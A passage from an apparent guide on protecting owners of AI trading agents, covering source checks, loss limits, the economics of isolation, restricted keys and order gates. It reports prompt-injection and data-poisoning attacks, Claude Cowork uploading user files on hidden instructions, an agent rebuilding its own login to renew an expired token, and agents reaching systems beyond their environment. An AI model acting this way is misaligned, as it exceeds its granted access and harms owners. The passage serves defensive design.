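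Requiring a second source works better, if that source is independent. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, this rule removed the effect of the fake SEC report. When the check failed for a quarter of 800 agents, as it might if one outlet copied another, the market still crashed in at least 80% of runs. The simulation also suggests that waiting for confirmation is not costly when bad news is true. After a real 8% fall in the share's value, 400 unrestricted agents pushed the price well below its new value, and their owners finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares.

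Code can recalculate many of the figures that an agent would otherwise take from text. In one *TradeTrap* test, a false price feed showed Apple down 60% in a day, and the adaptive agent bought nine shares. Comparing the feed with any other price source would have exposed the error.

Option prices need this check even more, because people cannot judge them by eye. They depend on implied volatility, the amount of future movement in the share price that the option's price allows for. In Wang and Saxena's example, an agent buys a 30-day call at 80% implied volatility before an announcement, and implied volatility drops to 25% afterward. The agent loses money unless the share rises by more than 8.7%, so an article that exaggerates the coming event can cause a loss even if the share goes up. Software can calculate implied volatility from the quoted buying and selling prices and ignore any figure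 in an article.

Before each trade, the software should read positions and open orders directly from the broker and compare them with the account data given to the model. The *TradeTrap* simulator kept a correct record in a separate file, so this comparison would have revealed the mismatch after the procedural agent's first sale. The check needs its own connection to the broker, because a compromised tool server could give it the same false data. It also has to allow for orders still in progress. If the records still disagree, the safest response is to stop trading, because the model cannot determine which record is right.

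### Limits that hold whatever the agent believes

Since no input check catches every slanted article, some limits have to work even when the agent is wrong. Wang and Saxena tested two such limits in simulated markets, both of which rely on market prices, not on the model. The first capped each position and stopped an agent from trading after it had lost 3% of a full position. With only this limit, the market still crashed in 6% of fake-headline runs with 400 agents, because the agents sold before any of them reached the loss limit. The second froze new orders for ten minutes after a sudden price fall. With both in place, the market did not crash in any run, even when half the agents acted on the false report.

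For crypto payments, Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved recipients. This would have blocked the redirected ElizaOS payment, whatever the agent's memory contained. The list is inconvenient for owners who often pay new addresses, and it fails if an attacker can edit it.

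## How much isolation is justified when the chance of failure is unknown?

A limit that applies regardless of what the agent believes also restricts it when nothing is wrong, so isolation always has a drawback for the owner. An insurer would weigh that drawback against the failure rate. Nobody knows the rate for trading agents, but an owner can often choose how much isolation to use without it, because the best choice may be the same across a very wide range of rates.

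### Risk and uncertainty

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) is the source of the distinction economists usually draw between risk and uncertainty. Knight used "risk" for situations where people know, from calculation or past records, how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual for anyone to form such a group. A car insurer with a million similar drivers faces risk, while the owner of a new trading agent faces uncertainty.

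Similar cases are hard to find. Two agents that run the same model may have different prompts, tools and limits, and a single agent may soon change. Moving one sentence in a prompt changed how the DX team's agents reasoned, so a record collected under the old prompt would be a poor guide to behaviour under the new one. The model's supplier may also release a new version. Some faults may appear only in a kind of market that the agent has not yet traded in. Even for similar agents, there is no public count of failures.

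Knight treated the difference between risk and uncertainty as a matter of degree. He wrote that even truly uncertain events become somewhat more regular when people group them by almost any similarity, so an owner can learn a little from other people's agents. He also thought that errors partly cancel out over a lifetime of decisions, so it is reasonable to act on a best estimate even when no records support it, unless the decision puts someone's whole fortune at stake. He warned that people believe too much in their own luck, especially when the outcome depends on their own judgment. Someone who has built an agent is therefore probably a poor judge of how likely it is to fail.

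### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a failure costs W without isolation and B with it, isolation costs k a month, and the chance of a failure in any month is p. The average monthly cost is pW without isolation and pB + k with it. Isolation is cheaper when pW is greater than pB + k, or

p > k / (W − B).

Take an owner whose agent could lose $200,000 if it had access to all their accounts, but only $5,000 from an account of its own. If the separation costs $30 a month, the threshold is

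30 / (200,000 − 5,000) = 1/6,500.

At that rate, an agent would fail about once in 540 years. One owner might expect a failure every five years and another every 50, but they don't need to agree. Both should isolate the agent, because both expect failures more often than the threshold rate.

The boundary may also fail. A thief who tricks the agent might find a password for the owner's main account on the same computer, for example. If the boundary fails in 10% of the incidents in which the owner needs it, isolation saves only 90% of the $195,000 on average, and the threshold becomes

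30 / (0.9 × 195,000) = 1/5,850.

This hardly changes the decision, because even a boundary that failed half the time would be worth paying $30 a month for if the agent's chance of failure were above 1 in 3,250.

Suppose an owner thinks the agent will almost certainly never fail, but allows a small chance, q, that it has a hidden fault that causes a failure in 1% of months. The overall chance of failure in a month is then 0.01q, which is above 1/6,500 when q is above about 1.5%. The owner would have to be more than 98% sure that there is no such fault to justify skipping isolation, and few people can honestly claim that about new software.

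The result depends heavily on W. Most failures would not take the whole $200,000. If a typical failure cost $20,000 without isolation and $2,000 with it, the threshold would be 1 in 600. If someone has $6,000 and the agent trades $5,000 of it, a separate account protects only $1,000 and the threshold is 3% a month, so that owner would do better to give the agent less money.

The same rule shows when to stop adding protection. Each further measure can only reduce the loss that is still possible, and that reduction has to justify its cost. Suppose the owner could cut the agent's account from $5,000 to $1,000, at a cost of $20 a month in lost profit. This saves at most $4,000 per failure, so it is worthwhile only if the agent fails in more than one month in 200. The first separation is easy to justify because it protects $195,000. Later ones protect much less, so they are justified only if the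 owner thinks failure is much more likely.

### Why average profit misleads

The break-even rule compares average costs. Averages work well for small losses that an owner can make up later, but they can be badly misleading when one failure would leave the owner unable to keep trading.

Suppose an agent gains 2% in a normal month and has a 1% chance each month of losing everything it holds. Its average monthly return is

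0.99 × 2% − 0.01 × 100% = 0.98%,

which looks attractive. But the chance that an account survives ten years is

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30%.

If 1,000 owners each leave $10,000 with such an agent and the agents fail independently, about 299 owners will finish with $107,700 and 701 with nothing, so the average of about $32,200 doesn't describe any owner's result.

Now suppose the owner gives the agent only 10% of their wealth and resets the share to 10% at the start of each month. The other 90% stays in cash and earns nothing. A normal month raises the owner's total wealth by 0.2%, and a failure lowers it by 10%. The table shows how $10,000 changes over ten years.

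| Months in which the agent loses everything it holds | Chance | Final wealth with 100% in the agent's account | Final wealth with 10% in the agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $107,700 | $12,710 |
| One | 36% | $0 | $11,420 |
| Two | 22% | $0 | $10,250 |
| Three or more | 12% | $0 | $9,210 or less |

The cautious owner gives up most of the possible gain, but comes out ahead in 88% of cases and never loses everything.

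In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of games before betting closes but is sometimes wrong. Betting everything each time maximizes the gambler's average capital, but they are certain to go broke if they play long enough. Kelly showed that they should instead bet a fixed fraction of their capital each time. Tijms (2024) describes the same strategy as always keeping a fixed fraction in reserve.

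The reason is that gains and losses multiply. The owner's final wealth is the starting sum multiplied by one factor for each month, such as 1.002 or 0.9. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so over a long period the average logarithm determines how fast the money grows. If the agent gets a fraction f of the owner's wealth, the monthly growth rate is

G = 0.99 × ln(1 + 0.02f) + 0.01 × ln(1 − f).

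With f = 0.1, G is 0.00092, or about 1.1% a year. With f = 1, the last term contains the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, meaning that eventual ruin is certain. Growth peaks at about 3.6% a year when f = 0.49.

The 49% figure is correct only if the failure rate is 1% a month, and a small error in that rate changes it a lot, so it does not show that the owner should hand over 49%. The next table shows long-run growth per year for two choices of f at different failure rates.

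| Monthly chance of total loss | 10% in the agent's account | 49% in the agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 2% | −0.2% | −4.6% |
| 5% | −4.0% | −25.4% |

If the true failure rate is 2%, the best share to give the agent is zero. An owner who gave it 10% would lose almost nothing, while one who gave it 49% would lose nearly 5% a year. Uncertainty about the failure rate is therefore a reason to stay well below the Kelly optimum.

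The assumption of a steady 2% gain is also optimistic, since most of the real-money agents described earlier lost money. Kelly's gambler bets nothing if every available bet loses money on average. For many owners, the share that maximizes growth is therefore zero, and any money they give an agent pays for an experiment.

Kelly noted that his result assumes the gambler keeps playing and reinvests the winnings. If play stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how much the gambler minds being broke. If the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and no reinvestment, Kelly wrote, he should bet the whole dollar each time on whatever has the highest average return. An owner who sends an agent $50 from each paycheck and withdraws whatever it makes is in a similar position, and can reasonably judge the agent by its average profit.

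The calculation with a monthly reset treats each failure as independent of the last, but an agent that has just lost everything probably still has the fault that caused the loss. The owner should find the cause before putting in more money. An automatic top-up would be worse still, because a faulty agent could then drain the other 90% one refill at a time.

Kelly's criterion also strengthens the case for isolation when the money at risk is most of what someone owns. Suppose the $200,000 in the earlier example belongs to a person with $210,000. Losing it would divide their wealth by 21. With logarithms in place of dollars, the break-even rate is

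ln(210,000/209,970) / [ln(210,000/10,000) − ln(210,000/205,000)] ≈ 1/21,000.

Paying $30 a month for isolation is then worthwhile even if failures are only about a third as likely as the simple rule requires. This fits Knight's exception for decisions that involve a whole fortune.

### Would worst-case reasoning forbid all trading?

Another approach, proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In our example, the owner's worst result over a year is a loss of $5,360 with isolation, including the $360 that isolation costs, and $200,000 without it. Wald's rule therefore favors isolation, but an owner who followed it strictly would close the agent's account, because not trading avoids any trading loss.

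Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, used a ladder to show what is wrong with this. The owner of a ladder suspects that it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 point in any case. Using it gains 1 point if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. The worst result of throwing it away is −1 and the worst result of using it is −10, so under Wald's rule it goes in the trash. Now suppose the owner can test it for free, and the test is right 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective, an owner who trusts the test will still use it in 1% of cases, for an average result of

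0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09.

That is slightly worse than −1, so the owner throws the ladder away even when it passes the test. No realistic amount of testing would persuade them to use it, and the same would be true of a trading agent.

Savage proposed instead comparing each result with the best one the person could have had in the same circumstances. The difference is now usually called regret. Under the minimax regret rule, a person chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, because the owner got −1 but could have had +1. Using a defective one has a regret of 9. An owner who follows the 99% test has an average regret of at most 0.09, so this rule makes use of the test.

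Under this rule, isolation is clearly the better choice. An owner who pays for a year of isolation and never needs it regrets $360, while one who goes without it and has a failure regrets $194,640. The comparison doesn't require an estimate of the probability of failure.

It is less convincing as a way to choose how much money to give the agent. Suppose an owner has $200,000, a working agent would gain 10% in a year, and a faulty one would lose everything it was given. If we ignore the small cost of isolation, some of the choices are as follows.

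| Money given to the agent | Result if it works | Result if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 | $500 gain | $5,000 loss | $19,500 |
| $18,000 | $1,800 gain | $18,000 loss | $18,200 |
| $200,000 | $20,000 gain | $200,000 loss | $200,000 |

Wald's rule gives $0, while minimax regret gives about $18,000, so worst-case reasoning of this second kind does allow some trading. But the largest regret barely changes between $0 and $18,000, and the answer depends on which options the owner considers. If the most they would consider were $50,000, the same calculation would give about $4,500 for the same agent.

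Savage thought people could reasonably use the rule when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what they might lose under other serious options, which explains the difference. A regret of $360 is small compared with $194,640, but the rule's best option in the table still leaves a possible regret of $18,200, which is too large to meet his condition.

The rule also leaves out what people do know. Savage imagined an even-money bet, made in the early 1950s, that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person should flip a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone would have bet against it. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the statistical methods he now considered ill-founded. Sadler (2015) discusses Parmigiani's 1992 charge that someone who follows minimax regret will sometimes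 refuse to pay anything for relevant evidence, and finds the rule more resistant to that criticism than Parmigiani suggested.

A more practical use of worst-case reasoning is to set a budget. The owner first decides how much they could lose without serious harm, say $5,000, and arranges the account so that no failure can cost more. Within that limit, they can judge the agent by its average results and let it take trades that might lose money. The budget rules out trades with no maximum loss, such as selling uncovered calls, however profitable they are on average.

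### The value of a choice that can be undone

An owner can enlarge a small isolated account later, but may be unable to recover the money if the agent is given everything at the start. Economists first worked out the value of keeping such a choice open for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that when people are uncertain about environmental damage, efficient policy will generally restrict the activity that causes it to some extent.

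*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their model with two periods. Someone can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, but untouched land can still be developed later, after people have learned how much it is worth in each state. The value of waiting comes from being able to use that knowledge.

The same logic applies to an agent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is sound and a 10% chance that it is faulty. With full access to the owner's money, a sound agent earns $1,000 every six months, and a faulty one loses $10,000 in its first six months, after which the owner stops it. Full access for a year is worth, on average,

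0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $800.

Alternatively, the owner can run the agent for six months with a trivial sum. If this reveals whether the agent is faulty, the owner gives full access only to a sound one, and the average result is

0.9 × $1,000 = $900.

So waiting is better, even though immediate access is profitable on average. If the owner waited but learned nothing, granting access for the second half of the year would lose $100 on average ($900 − $1,000), so it would be better to refuse access and get zero. The information is therefore worth the full $900.

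In general, if X is the later gain or loss from giving access, the value of learning before deciding is

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0),

where E means the average over the possibilities. It can never be negative, because an owner who has learned something can still make the same choice as before. Fisher notes that the result does not depend on any dislike of risk. Even someone who cares only about average profit should pay something to keep the choice open.

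But learning is essential. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis makes the opportunity to gather new information a condition for this value to exist, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the six-month trial caught only half of faulty agents, waiting would be worth

0.9 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $400,

which is less than the $800 from starting at once. In this example, the trial has to catch at least 90% of faults to be worth the delay. A short trial may well miss a rare fault, so an owner should not count on it as a substitute for a limit on losses.

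### What isolation costs

The $30 a month in these examples could cover about $17 in lost interest and $13 to rent a small separate computer. The lost interest is what the owner would earn by keeping $5,000 somewhere that pays 4% a year instead of as cash in the agent's account. If the owner also spends an hour a month on the extra account and values that hour at $50, k rises to $80 and the threshold moves from 1 in 6,500 to about 1 in 2,400. Isolation still looks cheap for someone protecting $195,000.

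Idle capital grows when an owner runs several agents. Suppose each of four agents uses $2,000 on average but needs another $3,000 in reserve for busy periods. In separate accounts, they need 4 × $5,000 = $20,000. If their busy periods are independent, a shared account needs a reserve only √4 = 2 times as large as one agent's, so

4 × $2,000 + 2 × $3,000 = $14,000

is enough. Knight called this consolidation, and it is the principle behind insurance. Here it saves $6,000 of idle cash, worth $20 a month at 4%. In return, one faulty agent could lose $14,000 instead of $5,000. Separate accounts are worth the extra $20 if there is more than a 1 in 450 chance each month that any of the four agents fails.

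The cost of delay is harder to estimate. An agent that needs more money for a trade has to wait for the owner to transfer it and may miss the opportunity. If its trades are no better than chance, as the DX team found, missing some of them costs nothing on average and saves the fees. Delay does more harm when the agent needs money to keep an existing position.

That problem is worst when positions in different accounts would otherwise offset each other. Suppose one agent holds 100 shares priced at $100 each, and another, in a separate account, has shorted 100 of the same shares with $2,500 of collateral. Together the positions have no exposure to the share price. If the price rises to $125, the first agent has gained $2,500 and the second has lost all its collateral, so the broker closes the short position. The owner of both accounts has broken even so far, but the 100 shares are no longer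 hedged. If the price then returns to $100, the first agent's gain disappears, and the owner has lost $2,500 that the short position would have recovered if it had stayed open.

In a single account, the gain on the shares would have covered the loss on the short sale. A quick transfer from the owner's reserve would also have prevented the forced closing, but the isolation that protects the reserve slows transfers. An owner who wants to protect the reserve and still let gains offset losses can keep positions that depend on each other, such as both legs of an option spread, in one account and isolate the strategy as a whole.

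## How are the agent's money, keys and computer kept separate from the owner's?

An isolated agent has its own money, its own restricted keys and its own computer, and a gap in one can make the others ineffective. For example, a separate $5,000 account offers little protection if the agent runs on a laptop whose browser is still logged in to the account holding the owner's other $195,000.

### A separate account for the money

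Robinhood requires the agent to trade in a separate account. This account counts towards the customer's limit of ten individual investing accounts, and the agent cannot place orders in any of the others. The share-trading tools that Robinhood lists include none for transferring or withdrawing money.

Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio, put in only what they are willing to risk, and limit the agent to that portfolio. Coverager's *Coinbase launches Coinbase for Agents* reports that an agent limited in this way cannot see the owner's other holdings, but that the owner can choose to let it use the main account instead.

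Separate portfolios do not cover everything the agent can do. They hold only crypto that the agent buys outright. US futures, which are riskier, are available only in the default portfolio, so an owner who wants the agent to trade them has to give it access to the portfolio that may hold the rest of their crypto. Agents can also buy market data through a payment system called x402, paid for from the owner's ordinary balance of USDC, a crypto token that tracks the dollar. Each payment is at most 5 USDC and goes to a provider on Coinbase's list, but nobody can reverse it.

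Coinbase warns that a research budget written in the agent's instructions is not a limit that its servers enforce. If no other account control stepped in, an agent stuck in a loop that made one maximum payment a minute would spend

5 × 60 × 8 = 2,400 USDC

in an eight-hour night. Most data requests probably cost much less than 5 USDC, so this is close to a worst case.

Shared margin weakens the separation much more. Suppose an owner has $50,000 at an exchange and intends the agent to use $5,000 of it. The agent buys futures with a notional value of $40,000, and the price falls 20%, a loss of $8,000. If only the agent's $5,000 backed the position, the exchange would normally close it before that money ran out. If the whole $50,000 backs it, the position stays open and the owner loses another $3,000. After a larger loss, the exchange could have to close the owner's own positions too. Robinhood's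 employee terms allow an agent account to have its own margin loan, but the owner is still the borrower, so even that account is not fully separate.

Automatic top-ups raise the ceiling on losses without anyone deciding to raise it. If an account starts with $2,500 and receives $500 every business day, a fault that goes unnoticed for ten business days can cost

$2,500 + 10 × $500 = $7,500.

An agent may also be able to top up its own account. Coinbase has a tool for moving funds between a customer's portfolios, and Coinbase's spending limits do not apply to those transfers. An agent with write access to both the main portfolio and its own could therefore keep refilling its own from the main one, which is a good reason to give it access to only one.

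Read access to the owner's other accounts helps an attacker, even though it doesn't lose money directly. Robinhood lets an outside agent read all the owner's accounts there, including account numbers, balances, positions and order history. Robinhood warns that this data leaves its security environment once the customer shares it with an AI provider. Someone who knows the owner's account number and last three trades can write a convincing e-mail that appears to come from the broker.

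The extra data can also lead the agent to misinterpret instructions. If the owner tells it to put 2% of "my portfolio" in one stock, it might calculate 2% of all $200,000 and spend $4,000 of its own $5,000.

### Keys that can trade but not withdraw

A key here means any credential that lets software act on an account, such as a broker's access token or a wallet's private key. One key can carry several permissions, and most trading strategies need only two of the four below.

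| Permission | Why the agent might need it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | To check prices, balances and open orders | Learn what the account holds |
| Trade | To place and cancel orders | Lose the balance through bad trades |
| Withdraw | Rarely needed | Take the balance |
| Change settings | Rarely needed | Loosen limits or add permissions |

At Coinbase, how far an owner can separate these permissions depends on how the agent connects. A key for the command-line tool has separate Trade and Transfer permissions. A connection through an AI app separates read access from write access, and write access covers both orders and transfers, although the owner also approves which tools the agent may use. The agent can't withdraw crypto or cash through either connection, except for the small data payments. Coinbase's servers check the permissions on every call, so an intruder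 can't bypass them by rewriting the agent's prompt.

An agent keeps its access after the owner clears the chat or deletes its local files, so owners can easily think they have disconnected it when they haven't. To end that access, the owner has to revoke the connection in Coinbase's security settings and separately delete any key they created for the command-line tool.

DX Terminal Pro, the system in which 3,505 agents traded real crypto, had a stricter design. Each vault was a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that controls funds according to fixed rules. Barton and colleagues report that the agent's side, in a role called the operator, could submit token swaps but could not withdraw funds, change settings or strategies, change the vault's ownership, or call other contracts. The owner kept control of withdrawals, settings and the pause button.

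Each of those prohibitions blocked a way to get at the money. An operator that could change ownership could make itself the owner and withdraw everything, and one that could change settings could loosen the limits on its own trades. The ban on calling other contracts was needed because a token is itself a contract with a transfer function, which the operator could otherwise use to send the vault's tokens to a stranger.

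The operator could still lose money by trading, and how quickly depended on two adjustable limits. The maximum trade could be set from 5% to 100% of the balance, and the maximum slippage from 0.10% to 50%. In a vault holding $1,000, an intruder who controlled the operator could lose up to $500 in one swap at the loosest settings. At the tightest settings, the largest trade would be $50 and would lose 5 cents to slippage and $1.15 to fees. The intruder would need hundreds of trades to lose $500, which would give the owner time to press pause.

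A thief can use an agent's permission to trade to steal its money. If the agent may buy any token, the thief can create a worthless one and make the agent spend its whole balance buying it from them. DX's agents could trade only 12 tokens, but software outside the blockchain checked whether a token was valid before submitting the trade. A thief who stole the operator's key could skip any check that the vault contract did not repeat, so the contract is the safest place for a list of permitted tokens.

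Owners can undo this design by giving an agent a more powerful key. Socket's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), an automated security audit, gave a medium-severity warning about an add-on that helps an outside AI agent manage a DX vault. The audit found the add-on consistent with a legitimate tool, but reported that it handles a "high-privilege private key". If that is the owner's key, the outside agent gains the powers the operator lacked.

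Other crypto products with similar names divide the permissions differently. In the agentic wallets described by TON, a blockchain network, the agent keeps its private key on the computer where it runs and can sign and send transactions. The owner can withdraw the money, replace the key or deactivate the agent at any time, but a thief with the key could empty the wallet first. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* therefore tells owners to put in only what the agent may risk. Somnia Agent Kit's *Agent Vault* has a daily spending limit, but the agent can withdraw money, which a DX operator could not do.

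A spending-limited wallet is useful when the agent has to make payments as well as trade. Circle's *Agent Wallets* let the owner set spending policies. Signing a transaction takes two pieces of a key, and the agent never receives either one. A thief who took over the agent could not copy the key, but could still spend whatever the policy allowed. With a limit of $100 a day, the thief could take $1,000 if nobody noticed for ten days.

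A stolen key is useful only until it expires. Microsoft goes further with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. When one of the agent's tools needs to log in somewhere, it receives a placeholder that works once, for one operation at one destination. A proxy, a program outside the agent's computer that handles its network traffic, replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. A broker connection built this way would let an agent place an order without holding the real key.

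Expiry doesn't help if the agent can renew the key by itself. In an early test at Microsoft, with no attacker involved, an agent's access token for GitHub, a site that stores code, expired. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens. A trading agent's key may also expire while a leveraged position is open, in which case the owner needs another way to close the position.

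### A computer with nothing else on it

A broker can restrict the agent's key, but it cannot easily tell whether the owner or the agent is using the owner's password. An agent on the owner's everyday computer may be able to reach saved passwords, a logged-in browser and a mailbox. Access to the mailbox is especially dangerous because many services use e-mail to reset passwords and confirm logins. For example, Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* keeps private keys away from the agent but signs in with a one-time code sent by e-mail. An agent that can read that mailbox can complete the login alone, and one of the wallet's tools sends USDC to other addresses.

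Anthropic recommends building limits into the agent's environment, because training and instructions affect only what a model tends to do. If a credential never enters that environment, it can't be stolen from there, whether through a user's carelessness, an attack or the model's own actions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The code can access the folders the user selected but not the rest of the disk, and the user's credentials stay outside the machine. A trading agent could run in a similar machine or on a cheap rented server that holds only its software, instructions and records.

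The trading agent should also be kept separate from other agents. After the Anthropic test in which Claude Code copied an employee's cloud credentials, staff shared the malicious prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, so the same text could have reached them. A trading agent that shares a chat channel, folder or memory with an e-mail assistant can pick up harmful instructions from any message the assistant copies there.

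The network should block every address except the few the agent needs, such as the broker, the model provider and the agent's data sources. This matters even without an attacker. Microsoft's agent once had to read a test screenshot but had no tool for it, so it uploaded it to a free text-recognition website that nobody had vetted.

Approving a network address can allow more than the owner intended. Claude Cowork had to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed that address. Outside researchers reported a case in which a malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, which the filter allowed because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that did not carry the machine's session token. An attacker can just as easily open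 an account at a broker or model provider, so a trading agent's filter should check which account a request uses as well as where it goes.

The proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed, while the standard isolation software underneath had been dependable. An owner without a security team should probably rely on standard tools.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that agents in 2026 tests reached systems outside their intended environment. An owner should therefore assume that an agent may reach systems beyond its own computer, and keep any master credentials somewhere entirely separate.

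Permissions can also widen after the owner has approved them. Microsoft found that a tool server could add functions without the agent's platform detecting the change. Robinhood has expanded what its agents may trade, so an owner who connected one early should check what it can do now.

Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The owner of an isolated trading agent should check its orders in the broker's own records, from a different computer, because an intruder could alter any report the agent produces.

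### What could an intruder do with a $5,000 agent?

For example, an owner might keep $195,000 in ordinary accounts and give the agent $5,000 in a cash account, with no borrowing, no sales of options and no automatic top-ups. The agent runs on a rented computer with no mail, personal files or other agents. A proxy on a different machine holds a key that can only read and trade in this one account. The proxy passes traffic only to the broker and to the owner's account with the model provider. The owner withdraws money and changes settings from a phone.

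An intruder then takes complete control of the agent and its computer, but not of the proxy or the phone.

| What the intruder tries | Can it succeed? |
|---|---|
| Place any order that the account permits | Yes |
| Trade away the whole $5,000 | Yes |
| Read the account's history and the agent's strategy | Yes |
| Run up charges with the model provider | Yes, up to any spending cap there |
| Send the owner false reports | Yes |
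| Withdraw the $5,000 | No, because the key cannot withdraw |
| Borrow money or sell uncovered options | No, because the account does not permit it |
| Trade with the owner's $195,000 | No, because the key covers one account |
| Copy the key and use it elsewhere | No, because only the proxy holds it |
| Reset the owner's broker password by e-mail | No, because the agent cannot reach the mailbox |
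| Keep trading after the owner revokes the key | No, although orders already sent may still go through |

With Robinhood's outside-agent connection, the intruder could also read the details of the owner's other Robinhood accounts.

The intruder can profit from the $5,000 without withdrawing it. Suppose a thinly traded option is worth about $0.05 per share and nobody else is selling it for less than $0.50. The intruder offers it at $0.50 from an account of their own and has the agent buy 50 contracts, then another 50. The agent pays

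100 × 100 × $0.50 = $5,000

for options worth about $500, and the intruder gains roughly $4,500. The broker sees two ordinary purchases that the account can afford. The owner's other $195,000 is safe, but saving any of the $5,000 would take a check on the orders themselves, such as a limit on how far the price may be from the option's estimated value.

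## Which checks can stop a bad order, and how many products enforce them?

The intruder in the last example could waste the whole $5,000 because the broker checked little more than whether the account could pay. An order gate is code between the agent and the market that applies stricter tests to each order and rejects any that fail. The agent can't rewrite a properly built gate, so the same limits apply whether a bad order comes from a software fault, a false headline or an intruder.

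### The same order, twelve minutes apart

Suppose an agent has a $5,000 cash account and already holds $1,200 of various shares. At 10:00 it orders 20 shares of another company at no more than $50.10 each, while the share trades at $50.00. The purchase goes through, but then the agent's data feed freezes. By 10:12 the share has fallen to $46, but the feed still shows $50.00 and no sign of the purchase, so the agent sends the same order again. The limits in this table are invented.

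| Check | Limit | Order at 10:00 | Order at 10:12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | Every field filled in, quantity above zero | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted asset | On the owner's list of large companies | Pass | Pass |
| Fresh price | Agent's quote at most 10 seconds old | 2 seconds: pass | 12 minutes: reject |
| Price band | Order price within 1% of the market price | 0.2% above: pass | 8.9% above: reject |
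| Order size | $1,250 | $1,002: pass | $1,002: pass |
| Largest loss on the resulting position | $1,500 | $1,002: pass | $1,922: reject |
| Total exposure | $3,000 | $2,202: pass | $3,122: reject |
| Order rate | 5 orders an hour | First order: pass | Second order: pass |
| Duplicates | No identical order within 30 minutes | Pass | Reject |
| Daily loss | No new purchases after losing $150 | $20 lost: pass | $100 lost: pass |
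| Human approval | Required above $1,100 | Not required | Not required |

A real gate could stop at the first failure, but the full list shows what each check can catch. The two orders are identical, so the checks on format, asset and size, which use only the order itself, return the same result both times. All five rejections come from comparing the order with the current time, the market or the account. Without the gate, the broker would have accepted the second order because the account still held about $2,800 in cash.

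If the owner has to approve an order, the gate should run the price checks again after the approval. An owner who takes 20 minutes to answer may approve a price that is no longer available.

### What a simple gate can miss

A limit on each order does not limit the total across orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests controls for trading agents on a simulated exchange. It describes a gate that rejects one order for 60 units but accepts six orders of 10 units each at the same price, because it checks each order separately. A cap on the combined total prevents this.

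*Live Trading with Robinhood*, the documentation for software that connects research agents to real Robinhood accounts, describes a working gate that limits each order to $25. Its listed checks do not include a limit on total daily spending, so 40 orders could still spend $1,000. The gate rejects an order if it has no usable price, and it reverts to $25 if someone enters an invalid limit. At Citigroup, by contrast, a missing price made the check on the basket's total value ineffective.

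The same gate reduces an oversized order to the limit instead of rejecting it. This matters little when the limit is $25, but if the limit is $1,250 and an agent requests 1,000 shares by mistake, the gate still allows a $1,250 purchase. Rejecting the order would be safer because a very large order often means something went wrong earlier in the order path. For sales, the gate reduces the order to the number of shares the account holds and rejects it if there are none, so the agent cannot sell short.

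The software accepts an idempotency key, a label that marks a repeated request as the same request, so that a retry after a lost connection does not place a duplicate order. The key doesn't help if the model runs again without a record of its first order and generates the same order, because the second request gets a new key. To catch that duplicate, the gate has to check for similar recent orders, and it will sometimes block a second purchase that the owner wanted.

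Related assets can also add up to one large bet. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a gate for prediction-market agents that limits the total money in contracts on the same event. Without this limit, an agent could put $500 into each of five contracts on one election and have $2,500 at risk on a single result. The gate also sends orders that must fill completely and immediately or not at all, which prevents half-filled orders like the one in the earlier $1,000 example.

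A price band needs a reliable price for comparison. In the theft scheme, the intruder's own offer of $0.50 was the best price in the market, so the agent's order matched the quoted price exactly. Wang and Saxena recommend that agents refuse option contracts that few people trade, and that brokers reject market orders when the gap between buying and selling prices is wide.

Gates also block some useful trades. Nandi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 act as a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Their strictest gate reduced its matched purchases and sales by about 15%. Of 89 rejections, 63 came from a rule against quoting at more than two prices on one side, and only nine from the cap on the total. The market was simulated, so the 15% may not apply elsewhere, but the breakdown suggests that an owner should record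 which rule causes each rejection before loosening all the rules.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Barton and colleagues report that owners of DX Terminal Pro agents had two settings for trade size. The Trade Size slider only guided the model through its prompt, and agents spent about 2% of their available ether per purchase at the lowest setting and about 95% at the highest. Owners also set a maximum trade size, which code enforced.

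Suppose a vault holds 1 ETH, the slider is at its lowest setting and the maximum trade is 20% of the vault. The owner writes a high-priority instruction to buy a token immediately with everything in the vault. The prompt allows such an instruction to override the slider, so the model might request a purchase of 0.95 ETH. The code rejects the request because it exceeds the 0.2 ETH limit, which the instruction cannot change.

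However, the limit applies to each trade and depends on the ether that is left. If the agent buys the maximum on ten consecutive runs, the vault still holds

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 ETH,

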